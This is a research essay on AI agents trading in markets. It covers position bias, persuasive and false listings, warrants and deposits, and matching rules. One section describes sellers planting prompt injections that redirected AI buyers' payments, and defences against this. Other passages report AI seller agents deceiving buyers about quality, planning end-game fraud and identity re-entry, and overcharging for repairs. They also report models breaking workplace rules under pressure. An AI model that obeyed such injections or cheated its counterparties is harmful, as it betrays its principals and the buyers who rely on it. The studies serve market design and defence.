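The buyers in both studies ran on models from 2025 or earlier. Some of the same researchers have since tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and a preview of Gemini 3.0 Pro in the mock shop. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, a poster by Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues, reports effects in the same directions as before. A product's position still affects whether it is chosen, in ways that differ by model. The "sponsored" label still reduces sales, and the platform's endorsement still increases them.

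The effect of position seems to depend on the agent's reasoning effort and how much information the offers provide. Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, compared five models with data on human shoppers over 7,000 sessions. The agents looked at more listings than people did and relied less on rank to decide which to inspect, although they tended to skip the middle of the list. Position affected the final choice mainly for agents set to low reasoning effort. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, found that GPT-4o picked the first of two products 56% of the time overall, and about 65% when little else distinguished them.

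*Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested the newest buyers in these studies, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, by having them choose among ten data tools listed in random order. When the buyers could tell the tools apart by their descriptions, they took the first one 8 to 25% of the time, compared with 10% for a buyer that ignored order. When the descriptions had become nearly identical, the buyers took the first tool 61 to 79% of the time. So better models still favor the first tool listed, but they seem to do so mainly when the descriptions give them little basis for choosing.

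Evidence on first-proposal bias in newer systems is less direct. Two 2026 papers examine the pull of early offers, but neither measures whether a 2026 buying agent would wait for a second proposal before paying. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* describes a selling agent facing three buyers who all opened with bids between $9 and $10.50. Before training, the agent pursued the highest opening bidder, who could pay at most $25.40, and never spoke to a buyer who could have paid $40.11. After training, it tried all three before settling on one, which suggests that developers can train the habit away, at least for this task. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, the first offer in a market also pulled the other side's opening offers towards it, although the rules did not require this.

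### Honest detail, persuasion and injection

Sellers have reason to learn all this and to write for agents as they once wrote for search engines, a practice marketers call generative engine optimisation. Some of it helps buyers, as when sellers add barcodes and delivery times because products without them were left out of agents' searches. An honest adaptation gives the agent true information that bears on the principal's choice.

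Tang and colleagues show that buyers can benefit when sellers add detail to their descriptions. They tested ten real tools for collecting data from Amazon and ten for Instagram on 360 questions per platform, so they knew which tools could answer each question. A selling agent for each tool then rewrote its description over 19 rounds, instructed only to get the tool selected more often. With four of the five models used as sellers, most of the added detail was true. The buyers' success rate ended higher than it started in 11 of 16 markets, and it never ended more than seven percentage points lower.

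Rewriting can also win sales without telling the buyer anything important. Allouah and colleagues had a model revise one product's description for the AI buyers in their shop, and told it not to invent features. The product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three quarters of the revisions made no significant difference, but one raised a phone cover's share by 23.6 points. Neither the phone cover nor its rivals had changed, so the revision helped buyers only if the old description had left out something they needed. Otherwise it only moved sales from one seller to another.

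Persuasion goes further, using emphasis or pressure to make an offer look better than the facts support. To measure its strength, Buecheler and colleagues showed an agent two closely matched products, added one sentence to the description of one, and raised that product's price until the agent chose it only half the time. For GPT-4o, a sentence calling headphones the best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers, offset a 12.9% higher price, or about $17 on a $130 pair. A recommendation by audio experts offset 19.8%. "Only a few left in stock" offset just 1.6%, even though GPT-4o nearly always chose the scarce product when the prices were equal.

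Some of these sentences would be useful evidence if true, and a sensible shopper might pay a little more for headphones that experts recommend. GPT-4o accepted a price 22% higher for a product that "9 out of 10 buyers keep" than for one that 1 in 10 buyers return, which is harder to excuse because both descriptions state the same fact. Llama-3.3-70B treated those two as equal, and Claude Sonnet valued the expert recommendation at under 2% of the price. Most of the models in this study were old and each test used only six pairs of products, so the ranking of the sentences is more reliable than the percentages.

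Outright false claims did more damage in the experiment by Tang and colleagues. When Gemini 3.8 Flash ran the sellers, about half the claims in a typical description did not appear in the sample output its seller had seen, and sellers copied each other's wording. The buyers' success on Amazon questions fell from 89% to about 30%, close to the rate for random choice.

In a prompt injection, a seller plants text disguised as an instruction, hoping the agent will obey it instead of comparing products on its principal's behalf. Persuasion, by contrast, gives the agent a reason, good or bad, to prefer a product. A human shopper would find the planted text odd and ignore it, but a language model receives its instructions and the seller's text in the same form and can confuse them.

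Bansal and colleagues tested both kinds of manipulation by adding fake awards, invented customers, frightening claims about rivals, or one of two prompt injections, one stronger than the other, to what one business wrote about itself. Resistance varied a great deal between models available at the same time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost completely unaffected. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted everything except the stronger injection, which worked on it in the restaurant market. With GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4b, injection could redirect every payment to the manipulative business. The small models also paid more to businesses with fake awards and invented customers.

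### How well the defences work

The easiest defence is to tell the agent not to be biased, but this works badly. When Allouah and colleagues told agents to ignore position, listings at the top of the page kept most of their advantage. But telling agents to put price first made them more sensitive to price and less influenced by endorsements. Models seem better at following instructions about what the principal wants than about how to read a page.

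A fixed comparison procedure leaves less of the decision to the model. The developer might have the agent wait ten seconds or collect five offers, extract the same facts from each, discard any that fail the principal's requirements, and rank the rest by a set rule in ordinary code. In the dinner example, an agent that waited ten seconds would receive both offers, so the faster seller would gain nothing from its four-second head start. *Parallelism or Concession?* (2026), a paper on agents that negotiate purchases, similarly recommends leaving the conversation to the language model, making economic decisions centrally, and enforcing price caps outside the model, where no seller's message can change them.

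Such a procedure needs a good rule. Someone has to decide how many dollars a quieter dishwasher is worth, and agents often know too little about the people they buy for to do that well. The procedure also still relies on facts from sellers. A fixed rule would ignore flattering adjectives, but it would accept false claims about noise levels as well as true ones, and sellers who learned the rule could tailor their listings to it.

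Structured listings, which give every product the same fields in the same format, make extraction easier and leave less room for persuasion, but they don't remove the effect of order. Allouah and colleagues replaced the web page with a ranked list of product data, without pictures, and found that position and endorsements still affected the models' choices. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 favoured the first item, and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the third.

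Shuffling the order of offers takes little computing and makes the market fairer to sellers, because each gets the good position equally often, but it helps the individual buyer much less. Under random order, an agent that always takes the first of two products will choose each half the time, which Buecheler and colleagues point out can look as if it compared them carefully and had no preference. In the worst markets Tang and colleagues studied, the order was random for every question, so buyers who took whatever came first were in effect picking tools at random. An agent could do better by comparing the same offers several times in different orders and treating a choice that keeps changing as a sign that it can't tell them apart. This takes more computing time, but would probably be worth it for a $600 television.

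Developers try to prevent injection by separating data from instructions, which means marking sellers' text as untrusted and training the model to follow instructions only from its principal and developer. The strong results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggest that models can become much more resistant, although a test with a few fixed attacks can't show how a model would cope with a seller who keeps trying new ones. Separation also doesn't stop persuasion or lies, because they contain no instructions. *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads* (Davidson, Šakota and colleagues, 2026) found that false information can steer some frontier models even without instructions in it.

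The remaining defence is to check what sellers claim. Gemini 3.8 Flash exaggerated much less when one added sentence asked sellers to claim only what their tools return, but a seller who profits from exaggeration has little reason to include that sentence. Tang and colleagues propose that the platform publish, next to each seller's description, its own record of what the tool returned. That works for data tools because the platform can observe them running, but an online shop that ships televisions can check claims about them only through customer returns and complaints.

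## Do honesty and quality survive when agents trade with agents?

If buyers can't check a seller's claims before paying, a seller of good products can't charge more than a seller of bad ones, and may stop selling. Economists call this adverse selection. AI agents could reduce the problem because they can easily inspect goods, or worsen it because they can easily invent claims. In the experiments so far, selling agents often cheated when it was profitable, and buying agents did little to stop them.

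### The market for lemons

The classic account, *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970), uses second-hand cars as its main example. The textbook chapter *Market for Lemons* gives a simple numerical version. Suppose the quality of used cars ranges evenly from 0 to 100. A car of quality q is worth q to its owner and 1.5q to a buyer, so every car ought to change hands. But only the owner knows a car's quality.

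At any price p, only owners whose cars are worth less than p will sell. The average car on offer has quality p/2, which is worth 1.5 × p/2, or 0.75p, to a buyer. At a price of 80, for example, the average car has quality 40 and is worth 60 to a buyer. If the price drops to 60, owners whose cars are worth more than that withdraw, the average quality falls to 30, and the average car is worth only 45 to a buyer. Buyers would overpay at every price, so trade collapses. Selling all the cars would have produced an average gain of 25 per car.

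A buying agent could help without learning any car's exact quality. Suppose it could spot every car below quality 34. The remaining cars would average 67 and be worth about 100 to buyers, so even the owner of the best car would sell. More generally, if inspection removes all cars below some quality, cars of up to three times that quality can be sold. An agent might manage this by reading the service history, checking photographs for known faults and asking fifty questions that a human buyer wouldn't have the patience to ask. Each inspection would cost so little that the agent could do the same for a $30 lamp.

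An agent can't discover facts that leave no trace in anything it can examine. A car's owner may know about a crash that nobody recorded, and no document shows how a builder will behave once paid. Documents are also weaker evidence now that a dishonest seller can use AI to write a convincing service history. Agents that hire other agents face the same problem. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) models a market in which weak AI systems sell at the same price as strong ones because their sellers imitate the better sellers.

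Most markets are probably less fragile than the used-car example. *The Price of Anarchy in Markets for Lemons* (Durvasula and Roughgarden, 2026) studies sellers who propose a price to buyers who know less than the sellers do. In one example, quality is either 1 or 2, and people differ in how much they care about it. Trade can achieve two thirds of the possible gains because a high enough price signals quality, since owners of poor items would lose too many sales if they copied it. Other outcomes in the same example achieve only an eighth of those gains.

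They also prove that, in a broad class of such markets, trade achieves at least π²/4e of the possible gains, where π is the probability that sellers receive the worst possible news about their product and e is about 2.72. This guarantee is only 2.3% when π is one half, and it shrinks as π falls. Trade is most at risk where very bad products are rare, because buyers may suspect every seller of having one, and owners of good products then can't get an acceptable price. A buying agent trained to assume the worst could contribute to this.

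### TruthMarketTwin: what sellers do when they can lie

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models lie about quality in a simulated online marketplace called TruthMarketTwin. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, ran all ten sellers and all ten buyers for ten rounds. Each seller chose whether to make good or poor products and how to advertise them. Buyers saw the advertised quality, the price and the seller's past ratings, but learned the true quality only after paying. The platform fixed the prices, so sellers couldn't compete by charging less.

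The researchers compared two sets of rules. Under the first, buyers could only rate sellers with a thumbs up or down. The second also let sellers back a claim with a deposit, called a warrant. If a seller had warranted a claim of good quality and the product was poor, the buyer could pay $1 to challenge the claim and collect the seller's $8 deposit. The table shows what each side gained from one sale.

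| Sale | Seller's profit | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Good product, honestly described | $4 | $4 |
| Poor product, honestly described | $1 | $1 |
| Poor product sold as good | $6 | −$4 |
| The same, with a warrant and a successful challenge | −$2 | $3 |

With ratings alone, sellers made an average of 45.8 fraudulent sales per run, about 13% of all sales. With warrants available, the average fell to 14.0, or 3%. Buyers' total gains nearly doubled, and sellers' profits rose by about a third because they made more good products. Warrants also reduced cheating in an earlier experiment by Mehta and colleagues, with AI sellers and human buyers.

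The incentives in the table don't fully explain this result, because the buyers bought everything on offer in every condition. Bad ratings therefore didn't reduce a seller's sales, and a purely selfish seller would have lied about every product. It would have earned $54 a round by selling nine poor products as good, against $16 for four good ones, the most its budget allowed. GPT-4o's sellers were much more honest than that. Warrants shouldn't have stopped a selfish seller either, since it could have sold its fakes without one. The sellers seem to have responded to the rule itself, or expected buyers to care about warrants more than they did. The experiment is weak evidence about reputation, because ratings had no effect on what buyers bought.

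Warrants would have had a clearer role if the buyers had been careful. A careful buyer would refuse any unwarranted claim of good quality, so sellers of good products would attach a warrant, which costs them nothing if the claim is true. Lying under a warrant becomes unprofitable once buyers challenge more than a quarter of false claims. A challenge is worthwhile if the buyer thinks the chance of fraud is more than one in eight.

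Lei and colleagues also asked sellers about their plans. All planned to cheat near the end of the game, when reputation would soon be worthless, and 63% intended to discard a bad record by re-entering under a new identity. The researchers describe this behavior as autonomous, but their instructions made profit the sellers' sole objective and allowed them to advertise any quality they liked.

In further runs, sellers could message each other and received news of financial trouble. With ratings alone, fraudulent sales averaged 7 to 10 per run, fewer than with warrants in the main experiment. Adding warrants cut them to almost none when the trouble was debt or higher platform fees, but only from 9.8 to 8.0 when it was a price war. How easily the sellers' honesty changed with circumstances matters more than the exact numbers, since each condition had five runs and results varied widely between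 them.

### Services the buyer can't judge afterwards

Buyers in TruthMarketTwin at least found out when they had been cheated. Buyers of a credence good can't tell how good it was or whether they needed it, even after buying it. Car repair is a standard example. A driver whose car works again doesn't know whether the car needed the $600 repair or whether the garage did a $200 repair and charged for the larger one.

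Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, ran such markets with GPT-5.1 as both experts and customers. Four experts competed for four customers, each equally likely to have a big or a small problem. The big repair fixed either problem and cost the expert $6. The small one cost $2 and fixed only small problems. A solved problem was worth $10 to the customer, who could instead stay out of the market and keep $1.60. Only the expert knew which problem the customer had.

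An expert could cheat by doing too little, doing too much, or charging for the big repair after doing the small one. The researchers varied which of these the rules allowed:

- With no rules, experts could do all three.
- With verifiability, customers could see which repair they got, so experts couldn't charge for a different one.
- With liability, experts had to solve the problem but could still overcharge or do unnecessary work.

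They also varied the experts' objective. They gave some experts no objective and told others to maximise their own payoff, to care only about fairness between themselves and the customer, or to maximise the two sides' total payoff.

In single-round markets, liability was the only rule under which every customer took part, whatever the experts' objective. Experts without a fairness or total-payoff objective still overcharged, typically asking $8 for either repair, but this left the customer with $2, which is more than $1.60. This overcharging moves money from customer to expert without leaving a problem unsolved. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) had already found the same pattern of full participation and widespread overcharging.

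With no rules, customers stayed away from all experts except those maximising the total payoff, and those experts set prices so low that they lost money. Verifiability should have helped, because it lets a customer work out from the prices whether an expert has a reason to cheat. At $5 for the small repair and $9 for the big one, the expert earns $3 on either and gains nothing by choosing the wrong one. At $4 and $7, it earns $2 on the small repair and $1 on the big one, so it gains by doing the small one every time. GPT-5.1's customers stayed away at $5 and $9 and all entered at $4 and $7. They seem to have looked at how low the prices were and ignored the expert's incentives.

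Erlei and Meub then ran 16-round markets without liability and compared them with a 2011 laboratory study of people by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter. In markets with reputation, customers could recognise experts they had used before but couldn't see how those experts had treated anyone else. The table shows how often experts chose the small repair for a big problem, so that the customer paid for a repair that didn't work.

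| Market | People | AI, no objective | AI, own payoff | AI, fairness | AI, total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules, no reputation | 73% | 100% | 100% | 2% | 6% |
| Reputation only | 64% | 87% | 100% | 5% | 3% |
| Verifiability only | 53% | 100% | 97% | 0% | 3% |
| Both | 36% | 99% | 100% | 2% | 13% |

Rules that exposed cheating reduced it among people but made little difference to the AI experts, whose behaviour depended almost entirely on one sentence of instruction. Once competition had pushed prices down, customers in the AI markets kept coming despite the cheating. Usually about three went to the same expert, compared with one or two in the human markets. They got low prices and bad repairs, although they could have punished the experts who cheated them.

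The paper's income figures are less reliable than these rates of cheating. If every expert does the small repair and half the problems are big, the market's total income can't exceed $12 a round. The reported average for selfish experts without reputation was about $15, so customers in that condition probably had more small problems than intended. This makes it hard to interpret the finding that reputation lowered customers' income with selfish experts and raised it with experts that had no objective.

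An instruction to be fair would solve most of this, but the seller writes the selling agent's instructions. With no rules, experts told to be fair roughly broke even, while those given no objective earned about $2 a round, so a business would have little reason to choose fairness. When verifiability was combined with reputation, experts told to be fair earned $1.15 a round and those given no objective earned $0.87. Verifiability may be useful even though it didn't make selfish agents honest, because it can make honest agents more profitable to deploy.

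### When a reputation is worth protecting

Reputation can give even a selfish seller a reason to be honest. Suppose an honest seller earns a profit of 1 on each trade and has a discount factor of 0.95, meaning it values a profit one trade later at 95% of the same profit now. Its future trades are then worth 0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ + ... = 0.95/0.05 = 19. If cheating would bring a one-time gain of 5 but end its business, the seller does better to stay honest.

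Reputation only deters cheating if buyers are likely enough to find out. A seller that cheats must lose its future business at least 26% of the time, because the 5 it gains by cheating is 26% of the 19 its future business is worth. A seller of fake headphones would probably be caught more often than that, but a garage that charges for unnecessary repairs might not be, which is why reputation does less for credence goods. The seller must also expect to stay in business. Lei and colleagues cite a study of eBay in which sellers' negative feedback rose by 44% before they left the site.

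Cheap new identities undermine reputation even when buyers catch every fraud. Suppose a seller can open a new account for 2, and buyers treat newcomers the same as established sellers. If the seller makes an extra 5 by cheating, it can pay 2 for a new account and still have future trades worth 19. It ends up 3 better off than an honest seller, and it can repeat this on the next trade. A human trader would have to register another company or find another shopfront, but the owner of a selling agent can copy the software and give it a new name.

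### Why a good reputation can tempt an agent to cheat

In this example, the gain from cheating stays at 5 however well known the seller becomes. In practice, a trusted seller handles more money and so can steal more. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models this problem mathematically.

An agent in this model has a reputation score and a track record, and both bring it business. In each period, it can either serve its customers honestly for a fee, choosing how much effort to put in, or take part of the money entrusted to it, pay a re-entry cost and start again with a damaged reputation or a new identity. The agent compares the total value of each path, including all later profits. The temptation to cheat is the difference between these two values.

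With the baseline numbers, an agent can steal 70% of the business it handles, or earn a 6% fee on it each period. If its reputation changes very slowly, it is choosing between 0.70 now and 0.06 every period. With a discount factor of 0.95, the fees are worth 0.06/0.05, or 1.20, so the agent does better to stay honest. With a discount factor of 0.90, they are worth only 0.60, and a well-established agent does better to steal.

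A small agent would still be honest in the second case, because re-entry costs a fixed 0.05 and the agent handles too little money to make that worth paying. With these numbers, the paper's formula implies that cheating becomes profitable once the agent has about 45% of the business a perfect reputation would bring. Buyers would then be safest with a moderately successful agent and most at risk from the one with the best record. Other numbers give the more familiar result, in which an agent with a better reputation has more to lose and less reason to cheat.

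The model also shows that punishment should destroy a cheater's old reputation. An agent that keeps some of its track record after cheating recovers sooner, so it has more reason to cheat. In numerical solutions of the model, forcing cheaters to start again under a new identity generally made cheating worthwhile in fewer situations than letting them continue under the old one. A forced restart deters cheating only if starting again is slow or expensive, so new identities that are quick and cheap to get are still a danger.

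A deposit that the agent forfeits if it cheats can help. With the discount factor of 0.90, a deposit of 20% of the business handled cuts the gain from stealing from 0.70 to 0.50. The fees are worth more than that, even after subtracting a modest cost of tying up the money. But honest agents bear that cost too. Gatta and colleagues find that an honest agent with a larger deposit puts no more effort into its service, and may put in less, because the deposit makes the extra business that good work attracts less profitable. They suggest paying interest on deposits or taking deposits in assets that have few other uses.

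The paper is purely theoretical and assumes an agent that calculates perfectly. Sellers played by GPT-4o lied much less than such an agent would have, and selfish experts played by GPT-5.1 planned to cheat even at prices where cheating earned them nothing extra. The theory probably better describes the owner of a selling agent, who decides whether to keep running it honestly or exploit its reputation for profit.

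### When the agent behind the score changes

Buyers can use a rating to judge an agent's skill, and the fear of losing a good rating gives the owner a reason to behave. A change to the agent or its ownership can undermine one of these functions without the other. If the owner replaces the model, the old ratings may be a poor guide to the new model's skill, but the owner still has a reputation to lose. If the owner sells the account, the software may be as good as before while the new owner plans to cheat.

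In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an agent's model changes but its role description, memories and standing rules don't. They put three models in workplace scenarios from 12 regulated fields and pressed them to break the rules. Gemma complied 97.1% of the time, DeepSeek 94.5% and GLM 93.8%. Two of the three swaps changed compliance by more than chance would explain, though one only barely. Every model said in advance, in every run, that it would follow the rules, so an interview wouldn't have revealed the difference.

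A drop from 97.1% to 93.8% means that rule-breaking has more than doubled, from 2.9% to 6.2%. Ratings would be slow to show it. An agent with 1,000 trades at 97.1% and then 100 at 93.8% would still average 96.8%. Giving recent ratings more weight would help, but buyers would still need a few hundred new trades to distinguish a real decline of this size from bad luck.

Changing the prompt can have a much larger effect. In Erlei and Meub's experiments, the same model almost never cheated customers with big problems when told to care about fairness, but nearly always did when told to maximise profit. A prompt can also lose its effect by accident. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking* (2026) describes agents that carried on an apparently normal conversation while identifying themselves as the underlying model instead of the character their operator had set up.

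Wiping the score after every change would punish owners for fixing faults and encourage them to hide updates. It would be better to keep one record for the owner and another for each version of the agent. Buyers could then see, for example, that a seller with a five-year honest record had installed a new model last week. Someone would have to record these changes. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) proposes rules for what must stay continuous when an agent moves to a new model or server, and for who may authorise its successor. Such rules could help buyers check that a successor is legitimate, but they would still have to find out whether it was as good as the agent it replaced.

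### Newcomer penalties, deposits and verified purchases

Platforms can make a new identity less attractive by giving newcomers worse terms. In the earlier example, the cheat came out 3 ahead after paying for a new account. If newcomers had to make their first four trades without profit, they would give up 3.5, and cheating would no longer be worthwhile. Buyers can impose this penalty themselves by demanding a discount from unknown sellers. But honest newcomers bear the penalty too, and a small business that expects only a few trades might never recover the loss. A cheat could also avoid the penalty by buying an established account from someone who is leaving the market.

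A deposit of slightly more than 3 would deter the same fraud, and an honest seller would get it back on leaving. At a discount factor of 0.95, tying up that money costs the seller about 0.15 per trade, or 15% of its profit. Over all future trades, the cost adds up to about 2.9, somewhat less than the newcomer penalty, and interest on the deposit would reduce it further. A deposit also deters fraud by a seller who is about to leave, which the threat of a bad reputation doesn't.

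The deposit has to cover all of a seller's open orders. A selling agent can deal with a thousand customers at once and cheat them all before the first complaint arrives, so a deposit sized for one trade would barely deter it. Someone also has to decide who is telling the truth. In TruthMarketTwin, a challenge cost $1 and always gave the right answer, but a real buyer who stood to collect the deposit might claim that a genuine product was fake. ERC-8183, a proposed standard for hiring agents through the Ethereum blockchain, has an evaluator decide whether to release the customer's payment or refund it, which only helps if the evaluator is honest and can judge the work.

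Platforms can also accept ratings only from verified buyers. This stops people from posting reviews without buying anything, but it doesn't stop a seller from creating fake customers. When one party uses many false identities, it is called a Sybil attack, and agents make it easier because they can place the orders and write the reviews. The seller is paying itself, so each fake review costs little more than the platform's fee. At a fee of 5%, a hundred fake sales at $10 each would cost $50. Weighting ratings by the value of the purchase makes this fraud more expensive, and prevents a seller from using a reputation built on selling phone cases to cheat people who buy phones.

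Verified ratings improve what buyers know, but they don't make a new identity more expensive, so a platform would still need penalties or deposits. Signed credentials that link several accounts to one owner would make these measures harder to evade. I expect deposits combined with verified ratings to work best for most physical goods, because the buyer can usually show that a product is fake or broken. Repairs and professional advice are harder to police, since customers who don't know they were cheated won't leave a bad rating or claim a deposit. For these services, liability for unsolved problems would prevent the worst outcome, but detecting overcharging would take an independent expert or a second agent to examine the work.

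## What trading rules suit a market of agents?

Deposits and verified ratings give sellers a reason to be honest, but a market also needs rules for how buyers and sellers find each other, how they settle on a price, and who gets the goods when there aren't enough. Most existing rules suit people, who have little time and mostly dislike haggling. Agents can haggle for far longer but often have too little information about what their principals want, so different rules may suit them.

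### Designs that were too much trouble for people

Chen and colleagues argue that trading rules have stayed simple largely because people find strategizing tiring, citing eBay's move from auctions to posted prices. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to make more elaborate market designs practical by making search, negotiation and contracting much easier. An agent is limited more by computing power than by time, so it could start negotiating over a summer rental 18 months ahead.

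Their main example is deferred acceptance, a matching procedure that David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. Each job seeker applies to their favourite employer. Each employer provisionally keeps its best applicant and rejects the others, who apply to their next choice. An employer drops the applicant it is keeping if a better one applies, and the process continues until there are no more applications to make. The result is stable, meaning that no job seeker and employer would both prefer each other to the partners they got. Job seekers also gain nothing by lying about their preferences.

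However, everyone has to rank all their options, and few people would rank 300 employers. Platforms such as Upwork and Tinder make recommendations instead, which tend to steer everyone towards the same "best" options and leave many people unmatched. An agent could produce the ranking from a written description, much as the language model did in Rusak and colleagues' experiment. The quality of the ranking depends on how complicated the person's tastes are. A house seller mostly cares about price and speed, while a buyer may care about dozens of things.

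Agents could also ask questions that people avoid. A job applicant may not want to ask about maternity leave, because the employer could draw conclusions from the question. If all applicants' agents commit in advance to asking every question the law allows, asking about leave no longer reveals anything about the applicant.

### When every agent contacts a hundred sellers

Messages that take little effort to write also cause congestion. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of job applications, where applicants can use AI to write a tailored cover letter with almost no effort. Employers then receive far more applications and find it harder to pick the right person, partly because a tailored letter no longer shows that the applicant is especially interested.

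Suppose 1,000 people each want a sofa moved across town, and 300 firms offer to do it. The firms' costs for any one job are spread evenly between $80 and $120, depending on where their vans are, and each firm quotes its cost. The lowest of n quotes averages 80 + 40/(n + 1) dollars, which is $90 for a person who asks three firms and about $80.40 for an agent that asks 100. The agent's 97 extra messages save its principal an average of about $9.60.

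The firms now receive 100,000 requests instead of 3,000, or 333 each instead of 10, but there are still only 1,000 sofas to move. If answering a request costs a firm 10 cents, the extra requests cost the firms $9.70 per job, which is slightly more than the buyer saves. The firms would have to add this to their prices. If an employee had to spend five minutes on each request, a firm would need 28 hours to answer all 333, and it would probably ignore most of them.

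In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) ask whether congestion could erase the gains from cheaper search. In this example it does. But if answering a request cost 1 cent, the extra requests would cost the firms only 97 cents per job, and most of the saving would remain. The answer therefore depends on how far sellers can automate their replies.

A message fee is one remedy. If buyers had to pay a firm 10 cents for each request, an agent would keep requesting quotes only while the next one was likely to save more than 10 cents, and it would stop after 19 firms. The table compares the results for one job.

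| Firms contacted | Average best quote | Cost of answering | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $90.00 | $0.30 | $90.30 |
| 19 | $82.00 | $1.90 | $83.90 |
| 100 | $80.40 | $10.00 | $90.40 |

The internet company Cloudflare already offers a similar system, "pay-per-crawl", which lets website owners charge automated visitors. Shahidi and colleagues also expect platforms to charge for posts and to limit how many requests an agent can make. A limit of 19 requests would work as well as the fee in this example, but one limit can't suit every purchase. If quotes varied by $4 instead of $40, an agent should ask only 5 firms, and if they varied by $400, it should ask 62. A limit also gives buyers a reason to run several agents under different names, which wouldn't save them any money under a fee.

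With central matching, each buyer would send one description to a platform and each firm would send one list of prices and free slots. That would take 1,300 messages instead of 100,000. But everyone would then depend on the platform to compare the offers fairly.

Congestion can also arise when agents send few messages but all prefer the same seller. In *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) simulated a freight market in which 50 agents chose among 20 carriers every day for 30 days. Each agent listed three carriers in order of preference, and its load went to the first one with room. On the first day, up to 76% of the requests went to a single carrier, although even the largest carrier had room for only four or five average loads.

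In a simulation with invented carriers, showing agents how much capacity each carrier had left cut the concentration of business by a third and doubled the shippers' gains from trade. Shuffling the list, mixing models from different companies and showing carriers' popularity had no clear effect. Shorter lists helped agents built on two of the three companies' models. With those models, concentration rose steeply once an agent saw more than about ten carriers. Other businesses, such as restaurants and plumbers, could easily publish their free slots in the same way.

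### What each way of trading asks of an agent

The four common ways of trading differ in how much they require an agent to know what its principal values, estimate its own ability, and resist pressure from the other side.

| Way of trading | Knowing the principal's values | Estimating its own ability | Resisting pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posted prices | Whether the product is worth its price | Hardly matters | Must see through persuasive listings |
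| Open negotiation | The most the principal would pay, and which terms matter | Matters if the agent sells its own work | Must resist bluffs, deadlines and early offers |
| Auction | A value in dollars for each item | Essential if agents bid to do a job | Hardly matters with sealed bids |
| Central matching | A ranking of all the options | Hardly matters | Hardly matters |

Posted prices require the least from buyers and sellers, so they suit products like televisions and toothpaste. They work less well for a kitchen renovation, because the seller can't set a price before seeing the kitchen.

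Negotiation is more flexible, but worthwhile deals can fail. Suppose a seller would accept as little as $45 for a bike and a buyer would pay up to $55. If the seller holds out for $60, there is no deal and both lose out. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026), a survey of how technology has changed trading rules, starts from a 1983 theorem about this problem. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when neither side knows the other's limit, and either limit could be the higher one, no rule can guarantee that every worthwhile trade happens if both sides take part voluntarily, have no reason to lie, and get no outside subsidy. Better agents can't avoid this, because the problem comes from each side having reason to hide its limit. With many buyers and sellers, though, the loss can be tiny. Preston McAfee designed an auction in 1992 that gives up at most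 one worthwhile trade, the least valuable.

An auction can also remove the reason to bluff. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. A bidder's own bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays, so an agent should bid what the item is worth to its principal. This only helps if the agent knows that value. An agent that thinks its principal values a painting at $600, when the true figure is $450, will bid $150 too much.

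Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, compared negotiation with central matching. Five agents had to pair up with five others, for example as job seekers and companies. The agents ran on GPT-5.2 or Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the researchers repeated each set-up 100 times. Deferred acceptance, the central matching method, produced a stable result at least 86% of the time in every set-up. When agents negotiated with randomly assigned partners for up to 30 rounds, even the best set-up produced a stable result only 60% of the time. Negotiation worked better when agents could choose whom to approach. It still produced stable results less than 70% of the time in most set-ups, but did so at or near 100% of the time in three.

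The agents also told the truth much more often than people do, though not under every rule that makes lying pointless. In earlier experiments with deferred acceptance, only 45 to 55% of people reported their real preferences, even though lying couldn't help them. Lying also can't help under top trading cycles, a procedure in which participants swap places around a loop, but agents were sometimes truthful less often under it than under a rule that can reward lying.

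These markets were tiny, and the researchers gave each agent its preferences as a ready-made list. A shopping agent has to work out that list itself. In Anthropic's book swap, agents ordered only 61% of pairs correctly. Central matching protects principals from bad bargaining, but it would still act on an agent's mistakes about what its principal wants.

### Auctions among agents that misjudge themselves

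Agents that bid to do work for other agents need accurate estimates of how likely they are to succeed and what the attempt will cost. In *MarketBench*, Fradkin and Krishnan (2026) tested six models on 93 real software problems. Before each attempt, the model estimated its chance of success and how many tokens it would use. Tokens are the units of text that AI companies charge for.

The models had similar success rates, between 75% and 81%, but their average estimates of their own success rates ranged from 61% to 93%. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's average estimate was 93% and GPT-5.2's was 63%, while both succeeded 81% of the time. The estimates of token use were worse. Gemini's typical estimate was about 1,800 tokens, but it typically used 56,000.

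Fradkin and Krishnan then calculated what each model would bid in an auction. The winner receives its payment only if it succeeds, and loses $2 if it fails. A model that believes its chance of success is p breaks even with a bid of

(computing cost + $2 × (1 − p)) / p.

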